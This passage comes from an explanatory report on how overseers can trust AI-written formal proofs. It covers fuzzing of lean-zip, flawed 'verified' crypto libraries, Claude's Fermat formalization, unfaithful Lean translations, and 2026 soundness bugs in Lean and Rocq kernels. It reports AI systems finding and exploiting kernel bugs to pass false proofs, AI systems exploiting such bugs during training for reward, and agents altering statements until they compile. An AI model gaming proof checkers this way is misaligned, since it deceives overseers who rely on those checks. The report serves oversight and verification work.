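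A Claude agent then ran 16 fuzzers on six parts of the library for about 19 hours, starting from 359 sample files. It wrote another 48 files modeled on known zlib flaws and used tools that detect invalid memory access in a running program. Gopinathan reports that in 105,823,818 executions the agent found four inputs that caused crashes but no memory errors in the compiled lean-zip code.

Even that many executions can try only a small share of the possible inputs. There are 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, different four-byte inputs, and the fuzzers could have covered at most 2.5% of them. The fuzzers looked for crashes and memory errors, whereas the theorem says that decompressing the compressed data returns the original, for every input up to its size limit. Gopinathan does not report testing this.

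The absence of memory errors is probably due more to the Lean language than to the proofs. Lean is designed to prevent ordinary programs from reading or writing outside an array, even without proofs. The archive code had no proofs, and the agent found no memory errors there either. To measure what the proofs contributed, someone would have to run the same test on an unverified compression library written in Lean.

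### Where the two flaws were

One flaw was in the code that reads ZIP archives. The code reserved as much memory as the file's header specified, without comparing that amount with the file's actual size. A tiny file could therefore make the program run out of memory and crash.

lean-zip had no theorems about this code. Even Gopinathan's post first describes the code under test as "purely the verified code", and explains only later that the archive reader was never verified. If a specialist can describe the boundary so loosely, an overseer should ask for a list of what the proofs cover.

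The other flaw was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that manages memory for compiled Lean programs. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes. Computers usually do this addition modulo 2^64, so if n is 2^64 − 1, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime did not check for this, so it could reserve far too little memory and then write past the end. The flaw affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time, and a fix was pending when Gopinathan published the post.

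This flaw did not make Lean's kernel accept a false theorem. In the proofs, an array of bytes is a mathematical object that can't overflow, but a compiled program keeps the array in real memory. The runtime was therefore part of the trusted base. A model of a circuit can differ from the deployed circuit in a similar way.

A file with a wrong stated size could trigger either flaw through the archive reader. Comparing the stated size with the real one would have prevented the crash and stopped such a file from triggering the runtime flaw through lean-zip, but other Lean programs would still have been exposed to the runtime flaw.

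### The dispute over the title

Gopinathan's title is a response to strong claims about lean-zip. De Moura wrote in his March slides, *Lean* (de Moura, 2026), that the AI had proved the code correct, and added: "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input."

Some readers objected that the title suggests an error in the proof, whereas both bugs were in code that Lean had never proved correct. Gopinathan replied that people run the whole program, so a bug anywhere in it counts.

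The critics are right about the proof. No one has shown that the theorem is false, and according to the post, both bugs are outside the proofs. But the title repeats a description that was already too broad. The theorem then covered only inputs under one gigabyte, and a round trip is only one part of being correct. In his May 8 slides, De Moura still calls the code correct, but he also describes the result more exactly as "Round-trip correctness, every compression level, machine-checked". That wording would have given an overseer a reason to ask about the archive reader.

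### Earlier evidence from CompCert

Gopinathan compares the result with a 2011 study of C compilers. The researchers built Csmith, which generates random C programs, and used it to test whether compilers translated them correctly. One of the compilers was CompCert, for which people had written machine-checked proofs in Coq. According to Gopinathan, Csmith found no bugs in CompCert's verified optimization stages but did find some in its unverified front end.

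The boundary was in a similar place, but the 2011 study is better evidence for the value of proofs. CompCert's main theorem is that the compiled program behaves like the original, and Csmith tested that property directly. The researchers also ran the same test on ordinary compilers, a comparison Gopinathan's experiment lacked, and found errors in their optimization stages.

Proofs can also establish memory safety in C, which does not guarantee it. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) presents 22 theorems about parts of another compression library, liblzma. AI agents wrote the proofs, with 1,595 sessions on one function. People kept control of the specifications, and Rocq checked the proofs. The work also exposed a case where the C standard does not define the code's behavior.

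Unlike lean-zip, this project works on the existing C code instead of a new version in another language. Its theorems depend on conditions that the calling code must meet and on assumptions about other functions. These limits are written into the specifications, where a reviewer can find them.

### Defects in verified cryptographic libraries

People have used formal verification in cryptography for years, and a dispute in 2026 showed how misleading the label "verified" can be. It concerned libcrux and hpke-rs, two libraries whose code and specifications were written by developers at the company Cryspen. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes 13 flaws that escaped verification, nine in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs. Kobeissi is not a neutral critic, because he works for Symbolic Software, which also sells security services.

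The flaws in unverified code had more serious practical effects. Fallback code mishandled byte order on some processors, which caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal's protection against quantum computers. hpke-rs lacked a mandatory check in a key exchange, and a counter could wrap around and reuse a number that must never repeat. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) reports that Cryspen merged its fixes for the first group of flaws. vuln.today's *Libcrux* lists patched versions for several defects in related packages.

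Three of the other four flaws concerned ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on a secret key. ML-KEM shortens some numbers to d bits and later restores them approximately. To restore y, it computes 3329·y / 2^d and rounds to the nearest whole number. A program can round this way by adding half the divisor, 2^(d−1), before dividing and dropping the remainder. The specification instead added 1664, which is the right number for shortening, where the divisor is 3329.

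| d | y | Correct result | Result in the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1665 | 2496 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 104 |
| 4 | 1 | 208 | 312 |
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 11 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Symbolic Software writes that the two formulas disagree on every input for the values of d it lists, but for d = 11, in the last row, they differ on 640 of the 2,048 possible inputs.

The code that users ran had the correct constant, so an attempt to prove that it met this specification should have failed and exposed the mistake. But Cryspen's build system was set to accept the relevant proof without checking it. A second specification error, a missing conversion between two ways of writing a polynomial, went unnoticed for the same reason.

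The third flaw was in a proof, which falsely stated that numbers from 0 to 4095 fit into a single bit. By default, the build skipped proofs in files that took a long time to check, and Symbolic Software found no automated process that turned those checks on. Cryspen's documentation listed the file as fully verified, although a comment in the file gave it a lower status.

The fourth flaw affected ML-DSA, a standard for digital signatures. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen's libcrux* (2026) reports that the proofs assumed, as an axiom, a wrong description of what certain processor instructions do. A proof that relied on this axiom would have been worthless as evidence, even if it had been fully checked.

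Shortly before the ML-KEM findings came out, Cryspen's chief research scientist defended the company's approach in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026), writing that no bugs had been found so far in libcrux's verified code. This remained true of the ML-KEM code only in a narrow sense, because the errors were in its specifications and proofs, and code isn't verified if no machine has checked its proof. Bhargavan also wrote that every change must pass verification again before the developers accept it, which is hard to reconcile with a build that skips proofs. According to the blog post *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw* (flyingpenguin), only 58.4% of deployed ML-KEM code has checked proofs.

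Bhargavan describes nine years of use of HACL*, an older verified library. Its developers generate 135,000 lines of code from verified sources and add about 1,800 lines of unverified C. They twice found errors in the specifications, but users more often found bugs in the unverified C, which is just over 1% of the code. Bhargavan acknowledges that verified libraries still need manual review and testing.

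Kobeissi found the same types of failure when he compared libcrux with Amazon's partly verified cryptographic library. The two projects differed in how well they documented the limits of their proofs, whether they checked the proofs automatically after changes, and how clearly they told users what was covered. An overseer can ask about all three without reading a proof, and also ask for a list of every proof the build skips.

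## Claude's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

Few people could say exactly what had been proved about lean-zip and libcrux, which was part of the trouble with them. Fermat's Last Theorem, by contrast, has a short statement that mathematicians have agreed on for centuries: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, in 129 pages. On September 4, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had written the first complete machine-checked proof. The proof is more than five times as long as Mathlib, the main library of mathematics for Lean.

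### How the agents wrote it

Mathematicians had already accepted the theorem, so the new part was the translation into Lean. Lean needs every step, including those that a proof for human readers skips as obvious or covers by citing earlier work. Claude mostly followed a 1995 account of Wiles's argument by Darmon, Diamond and Taylor.

The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic then moved them to a platform called Prove2Me. DAPLab (2026), a group at Columbia University, describes it as a tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. An agent can prove one statement by assuming several simpler ones, which other agents then prove.

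The successful run began on August 7 and lasted 11 days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* records that people occasionally commented on priorities but wrote no mathematics, and that the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. The agents wrote the statements of the intermediate theorems, and the final proof uses 29,511 of them. They also adapted 106 files from two earlier Lean projects.

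Other agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma after arguing that it held in a particular case. A second agent calculated that case and found a counterexample. Even if nobody had noticed the mistake, the kernel would have kept the lemma out of the finished proof.

### From "proved" to checked

Prove2Me marked the theorem as proved on the evening of August 17, but nobody had yet checked the proof as a whole. The platform compiles each proof separately and assumes the statements that proof relies on are true. If theorem A relied on B and B relied on A, both could pass without either being proved. One of the Claude agents therefore advised the team to call the result "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check".

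The team then made four checks:

1. It recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform.
2. It built them as a single Lean project, which fails if the final theorem depends on a gap or on anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms.
3. It ran comparator, which confirmed that the statement matched a reference file based only on Mathlib, and put the whole proof through Lean's kernel again.
4. It ran nanoda, a separate kernel written in Rust, with small published changes to make it faster. nanoda accepted everything.

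Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, leads a project in which people are formalizing a more modern proof of the theorem. He reports in a blog post, Xena's *FLT* (2026), that he compiled Claude's code and ran comparator on it himself, with the same result. A full build takes almost six hours on 96 processor cores, and Anthropic gave him access to a machine with enough memory. An outsider can therefore repeat the check without understanding the proof, given powerful enough hardware.

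No one has reviewed all of the mathematics. The project's own documentation states that the proof "has not been refereed as mathematics".

### What an overseer reads instead

As with the Ironwood proof, an overseer has to read the theorem's statement, the definitions it uses and the list of axioms. In Lean, the statement can fit on one line:

`theorem fermat (n a b c : ℕ) (hn : n > 2) (ha : a ≠ 0) (hb : b ≠ 0) (hc : c ≠ 0) : a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n`

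The symbol ℕ stands for the whole numbers from 0 upward, the parentheses contain the conditions, and the part after the last colon is the conclusion. If the definitions are the standard ones, the millions of other lines affect whether the kernel accepts this statement but not what it means.

The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a guide for people who believe they have proved something in Lean, explains how a reader can be misled even at this stage.

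**The name may not match the content.** Lean does not compare a theorem's name with its statement, so it accepts this:

`theorem fermat_last_theorem : 2 + 2 = 4 := by decide`

The guide's example is a complicated statement named `TheRiemannHypothesis` that means something else. Claude's proof contains a milder case. Its versions of several famous theorems, including one by Kenneth Ribet, cover only what the argument needs, and the documentation warns against citing them as the general theorems. These limited versions do not weaken the final result, because its statement does not mention them, but they could mislead a mathematician who reused them based on their names.

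**Familiar symbols may have new meanings.** Lean lets users redefine numbers and the operations on them. If someone redefined powers so that every power equals 1, the conclusion aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ would still look like Fermat's, but it would mean 1 + 1 ≠ 1. Comparator detects such a change.

The conditions need the same care. If the author forgot the condition a ≠ 0, the statement would be false, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³, and nobody could prove it. If the author wrote n < 0 instead of n > 2, the statement would be true only because no number in ℕ is below 0. The second mistake is more dangerous because the statement could still be proved.

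**The proof may use extra axioms.** Lean's command `#print axioms` lists everything a theorem assumes. Claude's proof uses only the three axioms on which Mathlib also relies:

- `propext` treats two statements as equal if each implies the other.
- `Quot.sound` makes it possible to treat related objects as equal, as arithmetic modulo 7 does with 1 and 15.
- `Classical.choice` picks an element from any collection that is not empty.

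A skipped proof appears in the list as `sorryAx`, and an axiom the author added appears under its own name. In Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, an extra entry in this list exposed a false proof of the same theorem.

The list does not include assumptions that are part of the statement. In May 2026 the company Logical Intelligence used its AI system to formalize a ChatGPT-written paper with a counterexample to a conjecture by Paul Erdős. As Buzzard explains in Xena's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, the Lean theorem established only that the counterexample works if a deep theorem of number theory is true. The result was legitimate, but readers had to notice that it was conditional. A month later, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI had a model write a 1.2-million-line version without that assumption.

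### Famous theorems and new statements

Fermat's Last Theorem is an easy case for an overseer because Mathlib already contains a statement of it that the library's maintainers have reviewed. Claude's project also derives Mathlib's statement, so nobody has to rely on one that Anthropic wrote.

A less famous result can be just as easy to check if its statement uses familiar concepts. In July 2026 an AI system found a counterexample that settled a 60-year-old question from Alexander Grothendieck, and another wrote a 1,076-line Lean proof that the counterexample was correct. Buzzard refused to read the 12-page explanation in English because an AI had written it, but he did check the Lean file. He first scanned it for harmful commands, since Lean code can delete files. He then needed less than five minutes to confirm that the statement used only Mathlib's concepts, that it made the right claim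 and that the proof compiled.

If Mathlib doesn't contain the statement, the guide requires a Lean expert to confirm that it matches the claim. This is harder for a new theory, because the expert also has to examine the new definitions. Comparator can't do all of this checking. According to its page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, some problems leave a definition for the solver to fill in. For these, comparator checks the axioms, whether the kernel accepts the proof, and the definition's type, but somebody still has to judge the definition's content. For instance, if a problem asks which numbers have a certain property, a solver could define the answer as "the numbers with that property" and prove it correct in one line.

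Software is harder still, because most programs have no agreed statement of what they should do. Somebody had to choose the round-trip property for lean-zip and balance integrity for Ironwood. An AI system may both choose the property and write the proof, which Tao considers the riskiest case.

### How often translations change the meaning

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI systems make mistakes when they translate ordinary mathematics into Lean. They gave eight systems 227 statements from four university textbooks. They accepted a translation if it compiled, which means only that Lean can make sense of the statement, and if two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each rated its faithfulness at least 9 out of 10. In a sample of 70 accepted translations, a human expert agreed with the models on 67.

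The best of the eight systems was an agent based on GPT-5.2 that could search Mathlib and test its translations in Lean. It produced 198 translations that compiled, but the two models accepted only 131 of them. Three people reviewed the other 67, and a majority judged 54 of them unfaithful. At least 27% of the translations that compiled therefore had the wrong meaning.

One of the statements was that a nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses must contain the identity matrix. The textbook assumes that every matrix in the set has an inverse, but the agent left this assumption out of its translation. Mathlib assigns 0 as a placeholder inverse to matrices that have none, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets all the conditions without containing the identity. Gemini and one of the three human reviewers gave the translation 10 out of 10.

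Across different versions of the agent, access to Lean's error messages raised the share of translations that compiled by 49 percentage points, but 22 of those points were translations that failed the faithfulness test. An agent that keeps revising a statement until Lean accepts it can change its meaning.

Newer models did much better, even with a single attempt and no tools:

| System | Compiled | Accepted | Real errors among rejected translations |
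|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% | 7 of 9 |
| GPT-5.2 agent with tools | 87.2% | 57.7% | 54 of 67 |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3% | 83.3% | 1 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0% | 83.3% | 3 of 29 |

People reviewed the agent's rejected translations, while two AI models reviewed the others. This AI review found 47 of the 57 errors in a set of translations that people had already labeled. GPT-5.2 alone decided which translations by the two newer models to accept, and most of its rejections came from its own mistakes or from defects in the textbook statements.

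The table does not give the newer models' overall error rates, because nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. The textbooks are also public, so the models may have seen them in training.

More advanced mathematics may be harder to translate. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) reports a pilot study in which 19% of an AI system's translations of graduate-level analysis changed the meaning. The paper gives three Lean versions of the theorem that every continuous function on a nonempty compact set attains its maximum. One is faithful. Another omits the word "nonempty", so it is false and cannot be proved. The third is trivially true because its two variables, x and y, can be the same point.

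Changing the word order alone can make a statement trivial in this way. "Some point y has f(y) ≥ f(x) for every x" means that f has a maximum. But "for every x, some point y has f(y) ≥ f(x)" is true of any function, since y can be x. A prover will prove the trivial version, probably faster than the real one.

Such errors also reach published work. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers, some with machine-checked Lean files. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that about 38 of 290 files (13%) did not state the theorem the paper claimed. That is far more than the few errors Zhang and colleagues found for the newest models, but the two figures come from different reviews of different kinds of mathematics.

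### A solution to the wrong problem

People can also write faulty statements. In November 2025 Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved a Lean statement of problem 124 on a list of Erdős's questions. Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, asked other Lean users whether this was a big deal. Buzzard replied that someone who knew the problem should first confirm the statement, because there seemed to be an issue with Google DeepMind's version.

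Aristotle had solved an easier version of the problem, and the harder version, from a 1996 research paper, was still open. Lean had checked the proof correctly, so someone had to compare the formal statement with the original paper to find the mistake.

Epoch AI, a research group, has since built a benchmark in which people set the Lean statement in advance and a model must prove either the conjecture or its negation. This prevents the model from substituting an easier problem. If the Lean statement doesn't match the intended conjecture, though, the model still gets credit for solving the wrong problem.

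### A five-page proof that people could read

In December 2026 Anthropic released a result by Claude that people could check by reading the paper. The result settles the invariant subspace problem, which mathematicians had studied for decades. The paper is only five pages long (Antipov 2026, *5 страниц против столетия исследований*).

An operator is a rule that moves the points of a space while respecting addition and scaling. A subspace is invariant if the operator never moves a point out of it. In a complex space of finite dimension two or more, every operator has an invariant line. The problem is whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional, separable complex Hilbert space (a space with lengths and angles) has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space. Claude constructed a bounded operator that has no such subspace.

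Anthropic's researchers read the paper, confirmed the argument and improved the presentation. Claude's result also has a Lean version, which outsiders have examined. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that three kernels accepted the proof and that it uses only the three standard axioms.

The auditors also traced the definitions to check that the statement was about Hilbert spaces and not just Banach spaces, which have lengths but need not have angles. Mathematicians already knew of such operators on Banach spaces, so a proof about those would have given the famous problem's name to a known result. Without the word "closed", the claim would be false, because for any nonzero point x, the finite linear combinations of x, Tx, T²x and so on form an invariant subspace that is smaller than the whole space.

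Someone overseeing this result has both the kernels' checks and the judgment of readers, who can tell whether the argument addresses the problem as mathematicians understand it.

### Correctness and understanding

Buzzard writes that mathematicians learn "essentially nothing" new about the mathematics from Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He was already 99.9% sure the theorem was true, and as far as he can tell, the Lean version follows the early literature. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, observed that the formalization had "hardly caused a stir". For Buzzard, the news was that AI can now formalize thousands of pages of research in 11 days. He expects this to expose gaps in other papers, including places where authors assume results because experts supposedly know them.

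His own project continues because it has a different aim, which is to add general definitions and theorems to Mathlib and create a document in which people can explore the modern proof. When asked to compare the two projects, Claude described its own proof as "not readable as mathematics". Anthropic had removed the agents' comments before publication, and about two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat one from another file. The proof is also hard to maintain. When the team updated Lean and Mathlib, 5,672 of the 29,511 proof files needed individual repairs.

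An overseer who only needs to know whether the theorem is true can accept all this. A mathematician usually wants more from a proof, such as the reason the theorem holds and ideas that might solve other problems. For Fermat's Last Theorem, Wiles and later authors provide these. The Riemann hypothesis had no earlier proof when Claude produced one in November 2026. According to Novaknown, Claude's proof has 17.4 million lines and six checkers have accepted it, but nobody can explain why it works. As with Fermat, an overseer can establish what the checkers accepted, because Mathlib contains a reviewed statement of the hypothesis.

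People can also misunderstand a proof they have read. Buzzard once read an AI-written summary of a theory he knew well and missed a false claim, which another AI system then disproved with a counterexample. Still, Anthropic does not think a formal proof should replace an explanation people can follow, and it expects authors to publish both.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires every 2027 submission to include a video in which an author explains the work. The program committee added this requirement because it believes AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. A video can reveal whether any author understands the argument, which no kernel tests, but it can't establish that the proof is correct. Wiles explained his proof in three lectures in 1993, and a reviewer found a serious gap two months later.

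## False theorems accepted by the Rocq and Lean proof checkers

Nobody has read all 13 million lines of Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so confidence in it depends on the kernels that accepted it. During 2026, people working with AI models found bugs that made the Rocq and Lean kernels accept false theorems. One bug let an invalid AI-assisted disproof of a famous conjecture pass two separate Lean checkers.

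People usually demonstrate a soundness bug by proving `False`, a statement that should be unprovable. Any other statement follows from it. For example, if 0 = 1, then any number a satisfies a = a × 1 = a × 0 = 0, so all numbers are equal and 2 + 2 = 5 is a theorem.

### The case for small and independent kernels

Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, argued for several small, independent kernels in his March 2026 essay *Who Watches the Provers?* People can examine a small program more closely than a large one, and a mistake in one kernel is less likely to appear in others that different people wrote separately. Lean's June slides add that a disagreement between two kernels can expose a bug that using either one alone would have missed.

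Lean had three complete kernels in February 2026, according to Breitner (2026), who works on Lean and runs a public test of such programs. The official one is written in C++. Chris Bailey wrote nanoda in Rust, and Mario Carneiro wrote lean4lean in Lean itself.

If one faulty proof in a thousand gets past each of two kernels, and their failures are independent, one in a million gets past both. That is very good protection against honest mistakes, but if an AI system can try a million variants, about one will succeed on average.

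Many projects accept any proof that passes the kernel's check. Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, describe how their company used two AI systems to write correctness proofs for cryptographic code. They write that "AI output cannot compromise soundness" because Lean's kernel checks every proof, but this is true only if the kernel itself is sound.

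The researcher Tristan Stérin tested that assumption by having Claude Opus 4.6 search for proofs of False. The model found seven in Rocq, two in nanoda, one in lean4lean and none in Lean's official kernel. The counts do not show which system is safest, because experts gave the model better hints for some systems than for others. Finding none in the official kernel is weak evidence that none exist, as with a clean audit of a circuit.

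### Two bugs in Lean's kernel in July

In July, Patrick Hulin found a soundness bug in Lean's official kernel with the help of a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean users can declare a value as "opaque", which hides its contents from later proofs. The kernel rejected definitions and theorems that contained free variables, which are variables that nothing in the declaration introduces, but it didn't check opaque values for them.

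The fix came out on July 22 in *Lean 4.32.1* (Lean Language Reference, 2026). The bug did not affect comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for untrusted proofs.

The next bug did affect comparator. It was found through the Collatz conjecture, which was still open in July 2026. The conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. For example, starting from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

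On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" that he had produced with AI assistance. Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda both accepted it. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix one hour later, according to their postmortem, excerpted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. They released a corrected version the same day.

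The missing check concerned nested data types. A tree, for instance, can be defined as a label and a list of smaller trees, which puts the tree type inside the list type. To process such a definition, the kernel replaced the nested part with a simpler auxiliary type. The replacement dropped parameters that the auxiliary type did not use, and the kernel never checked whether those parameters were valid.

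Lean's ordinary front end, which translates what users type, does check these parameters. To exploit the bug, somebody had to use a program to send a definition directly to the kernel. The resulting proof of False uses no axioms, so checking its list of axioms did not reveal the problem.

nanoda did not have this bug. It checked the parameters that the official kernel skipped, but in one kind of expression it did not verify the name of a data type. Jeremy Chen had already reported that flaw, and a fix was available about a week before Gopinathan's report. The "disproof" placed an invalid expression where the official kernel did not look, and it was an expression that the old nanoda would accept.

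Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner suggested that both bugs were found at about the same time because models strong enough to find them had become available. Under either explanation, an overseer with outdated software is at risk, since AI systems can read bug reports or discover the same bugs independently.

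Brossard's *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (2026) quotes a comment by de Moura that this was "going to keep happening" because AI systems are so good at exploiting such bugs. Some AI systems have already looked for them during training, where a false proof can earn the same reward as a real one. The security industry has also begun to treat kernel bugs like other vulnerabilities. In August, VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* (2026) gave the Collatz bug an official vulnerability number.

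### More bugs in August

Lean's developers then reviewed and strengthened the kernel. Their August 10 release notes, *Lean 4.33.0* (Lean Language Reference, 2026), list fixes for five soundness bugs, including the two from July, and for a possible sixth. Two of the five could get a false theorem past comparator if the user relied on the official kernel alone.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then reported three more, which he had found with the company's internal models. *Lean 4.33.1* (Lean Language Reference, 2026) fixed them on August 21:

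- **Remembered comparisons.** The kernel saved time by remembering which expressions it had found to be equal and linking those results together. It did not make sure that a linked result agreed with a direct comparison, so its answer could depend on what it had compared earlier. An OpenAI agent produced two different proofs of False from this bug.
- **Unclear types.** Lean applies special restrictions to propositions. When the kernel could not tell whether something was a proposition, it should have rejected the expression. Instead it assumed the answer was no and skipped a restriction.
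- **An overflowing counter.** Lean's runtime counts how many references there are to each object in memory. It did not check whether this counter had passed its maximum, which could corrupt the kernel's memory on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes free. The runtime error that Gopinathan's agent found through lean-zip was also a missing overflow check, but it did not produce a false theorem.

The same release updated GMP, a widely used library for arithmetic with very large numbers. Lean's portable Linux releases had used GMP 6.1.2, and bugs in older versions could make Lean's results wrong in rare cases.

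By this count, the developers fixed at least eight soundness bugs between July 22 and August 21. That doesn't mean existing Lean proofs are likely to be wrong. *Lean 4.34.0* (Lean Language Reference, 2026) explains that Selsam's three bugs require deliberately constructed input and do not matter to people who only check their own ordinary source code. But they matter to an overseer who cannot read an AI system's proof and so cannot see whether it contains such input.

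### A short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem

In September, Trail of Bits presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that was short enough to fit in a screenshot and that Lean had marked as correct. The firm had found the flaw that the proof exploits while testing new code-review instructions for GPT-5.6. This time the kernel was not at fault, because the proof explicitly relied on Lean's compiler.

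Lean's kernel can evaluate an expression by working through the definitions step by step. Lean can also compile the expression, run it as an ordinary program and accept the answer. This is called native evaluation, and it can be much faster. But the kernel doesn't check the answer, so a proof that uses it also depends on the compiler and some hand-written library code being correct.

Trail of Bits found a substring function in Lean whose compiled version did not always match its logical definition. Nobody had checked that the two agreed in every case. Running the compiled version and reasoning from the definition could therefore produce contradictory proofs, one that a piece of text was empty and the other that it was not. Any statement, including Fermat's Last Theorem, could then be proved in Lean from this contradiction.

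A Lean developer proposed a fix for the memory error in the function about 90 minutes after the report, and the project adopted it about 90 minutes later. Another contributor removed the remaining mismatch five days after the report. The flaw affected every stable version up to 4.33.1.

The Lean Language Reference already warned that native evaluation can produce invalid proofs wherever its answers differ from the kernel's. Any theorem that uses native evaluation depends on an extra axiom. Check marks alone would have fooled an overseer, who could have seen that the proof depended on the compiler by printing its axioms.

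### Errors that separate kernels share

These cases also show how much protection a second kernel provides. The table covers the Collatz bug and the three bugs Selsam reported, all four of which affected the official kernel.

| Flaw in the official kernel | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked parameters (Collatz) | Not shared, but an older version had another flaw that the proof used | Shared |
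| Remembered comparisons | Not shared | Not reported |
| Unclear types | Shared | Probably not shared |
| Overflowing counter | Not shared | Runs on the same runtime |

lean4lean had the Collatz bug because its code for data types is a port of the official kernel's, meaning that Carneiro rewrote the same design in another language. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that the program probably shares bugs with the official kernel for this reason and is not really independent. Rewriting a program can remove slips in the code, but a missing step in the design stays missing.

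nanoda is a separate implementation, yet it shared the flaw with unclear types. One possible reason is that Lean's rules are complicated and the official kernel is the main reference for how they work. A programmer who consults it to settle a difficult case may adopt its mistakes. Two programmers can also overlook the same difficult case without copying anything.

The developers conclude in their postmortem that checking with an independent kernel still works, since the Collatz "disproof" needed two different bugs. It is true that nanoda rejected most of the known attacks, and a current version would have caught the "disproof" too. But the calculation with one failure in a million assumes that faulty proofs occur at random. The "disproof" combined the two bugs in a single expression, even though they were unrelated. Once the official kernel had left a place unchecked, a false proof needed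 only some invalid expression that nanoda would accept there.

The number of kernels that accept a proof is therefore less informative than how different they are. To judge how much another kernel adds, an overseer has to know whether it shares code, design or a runtime with the others, and how old each version is.

### Paulson's criticism of large kernels

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, thinks that Lean's kernel does too much. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, posted on his blog Machine Logic after the Collatz case, he acknowledges that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too, but still draws lessons about kernel design.

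Lean and Rocq build the rules for data types and recursive functions into their kernels. Isabelle and a related system, HOL Light, construct these types and functions outside the kernel from a few simpler rules. If their code for nested data types has a bug, the kernel rejects the result, much as Lean's kernel rejects the output of a faulty tactic. HOL Light's kernel has only about 500 lines of code.

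In an earlier post, *Why not just use Lean?* (2026), Paulson also objects to storing complete proofs, which can take up tens of megabytes. He prefers a method Robin Milner developed in the 1970s for a system called LCF. The programming language treats "theorem" as a protected type of data, and only the kernel's rules of inference can create a value of that type. For instance, one rule takes a theorem "A implies B" and a theorem "A", and returns the theorem "B". Any value of type "theorem" must have come from valid steps, so the system can discard the steps afterward.

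A commenter, nrds, replied that Paulson had misunderstood Lean, and that it does not unfold everything into one enormous proof but saves work in much the same way as LCF. This answers only part of the objection, because although a Lean proof can use an earlier theorem without repeating its proof, Lean does store finished proofs on disk.

Those saved proofs also make a second kernel useful. Because nanoda receives the complete proof of a theorem, it can check the proof without running the tactics that found it. An LCF system that has discarded the steps can run the proof script again, but it relies on the same kernel. The LCF method also depends on the programming language to protect the "theorem" type, since a gap in that protection would let a program create theorems without proving them.

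A larger kernel also has practical advantages. Users of Lean and Rocq often run functions inside their proofs, and a kernel with built-in support for recursive functions can do this quickly. A very simple kernel has to derive every step of the calculation from basic rules.

Lean's history gives Paulson's criticism some support. Nobody reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel during its release history. To improve performance, the developers of Lean 4 added fast arithmetic for large numbers, nested data types and a direct way to extract a component from a structure. All three features were involved in the problems of 2026. GMP does the arithmetic, the Collatz bug was in the code for nested types, and the bug with unclear types let a proof extract a component that it should not have been able to access.

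This comparison exaggerates the difference, because no AI system of comparable ability ever attacked Lean 3. Stérin's results don't settle the matter either, since he tested only systems with large kernels, including Rocq. A fair test would give the same model equal time and equally good hints on Lean, Rocq, Isabelle and HOL Light.

Paulson also thinks the best form of transparency is a proof a person can read. In his limited experience, Claude's Isabelle proofs are legible, though often too detailed. He adds that AI can easily translate well-structured proofs from one proof assistant to another. Such a translation could give an overseer a more independent check than a second Lean kernel, because the other system may have a different logic as well as different code. Somebody would still have to confirm that the theorem means the same thing in both systems.

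### How comparator narrows the options

Comparator was already available when these bugs appeared, and its steps block different kinds of attack. According to Lean's *Comparator*, the tool compiles the submitted file in a sandbox, which restricts the code's access to the rest of the computer, and exports the result as data. The submitted program therefore never runs in the same process as the kernel that decides whether to accept the proof, which blocks the bug Hulin found.

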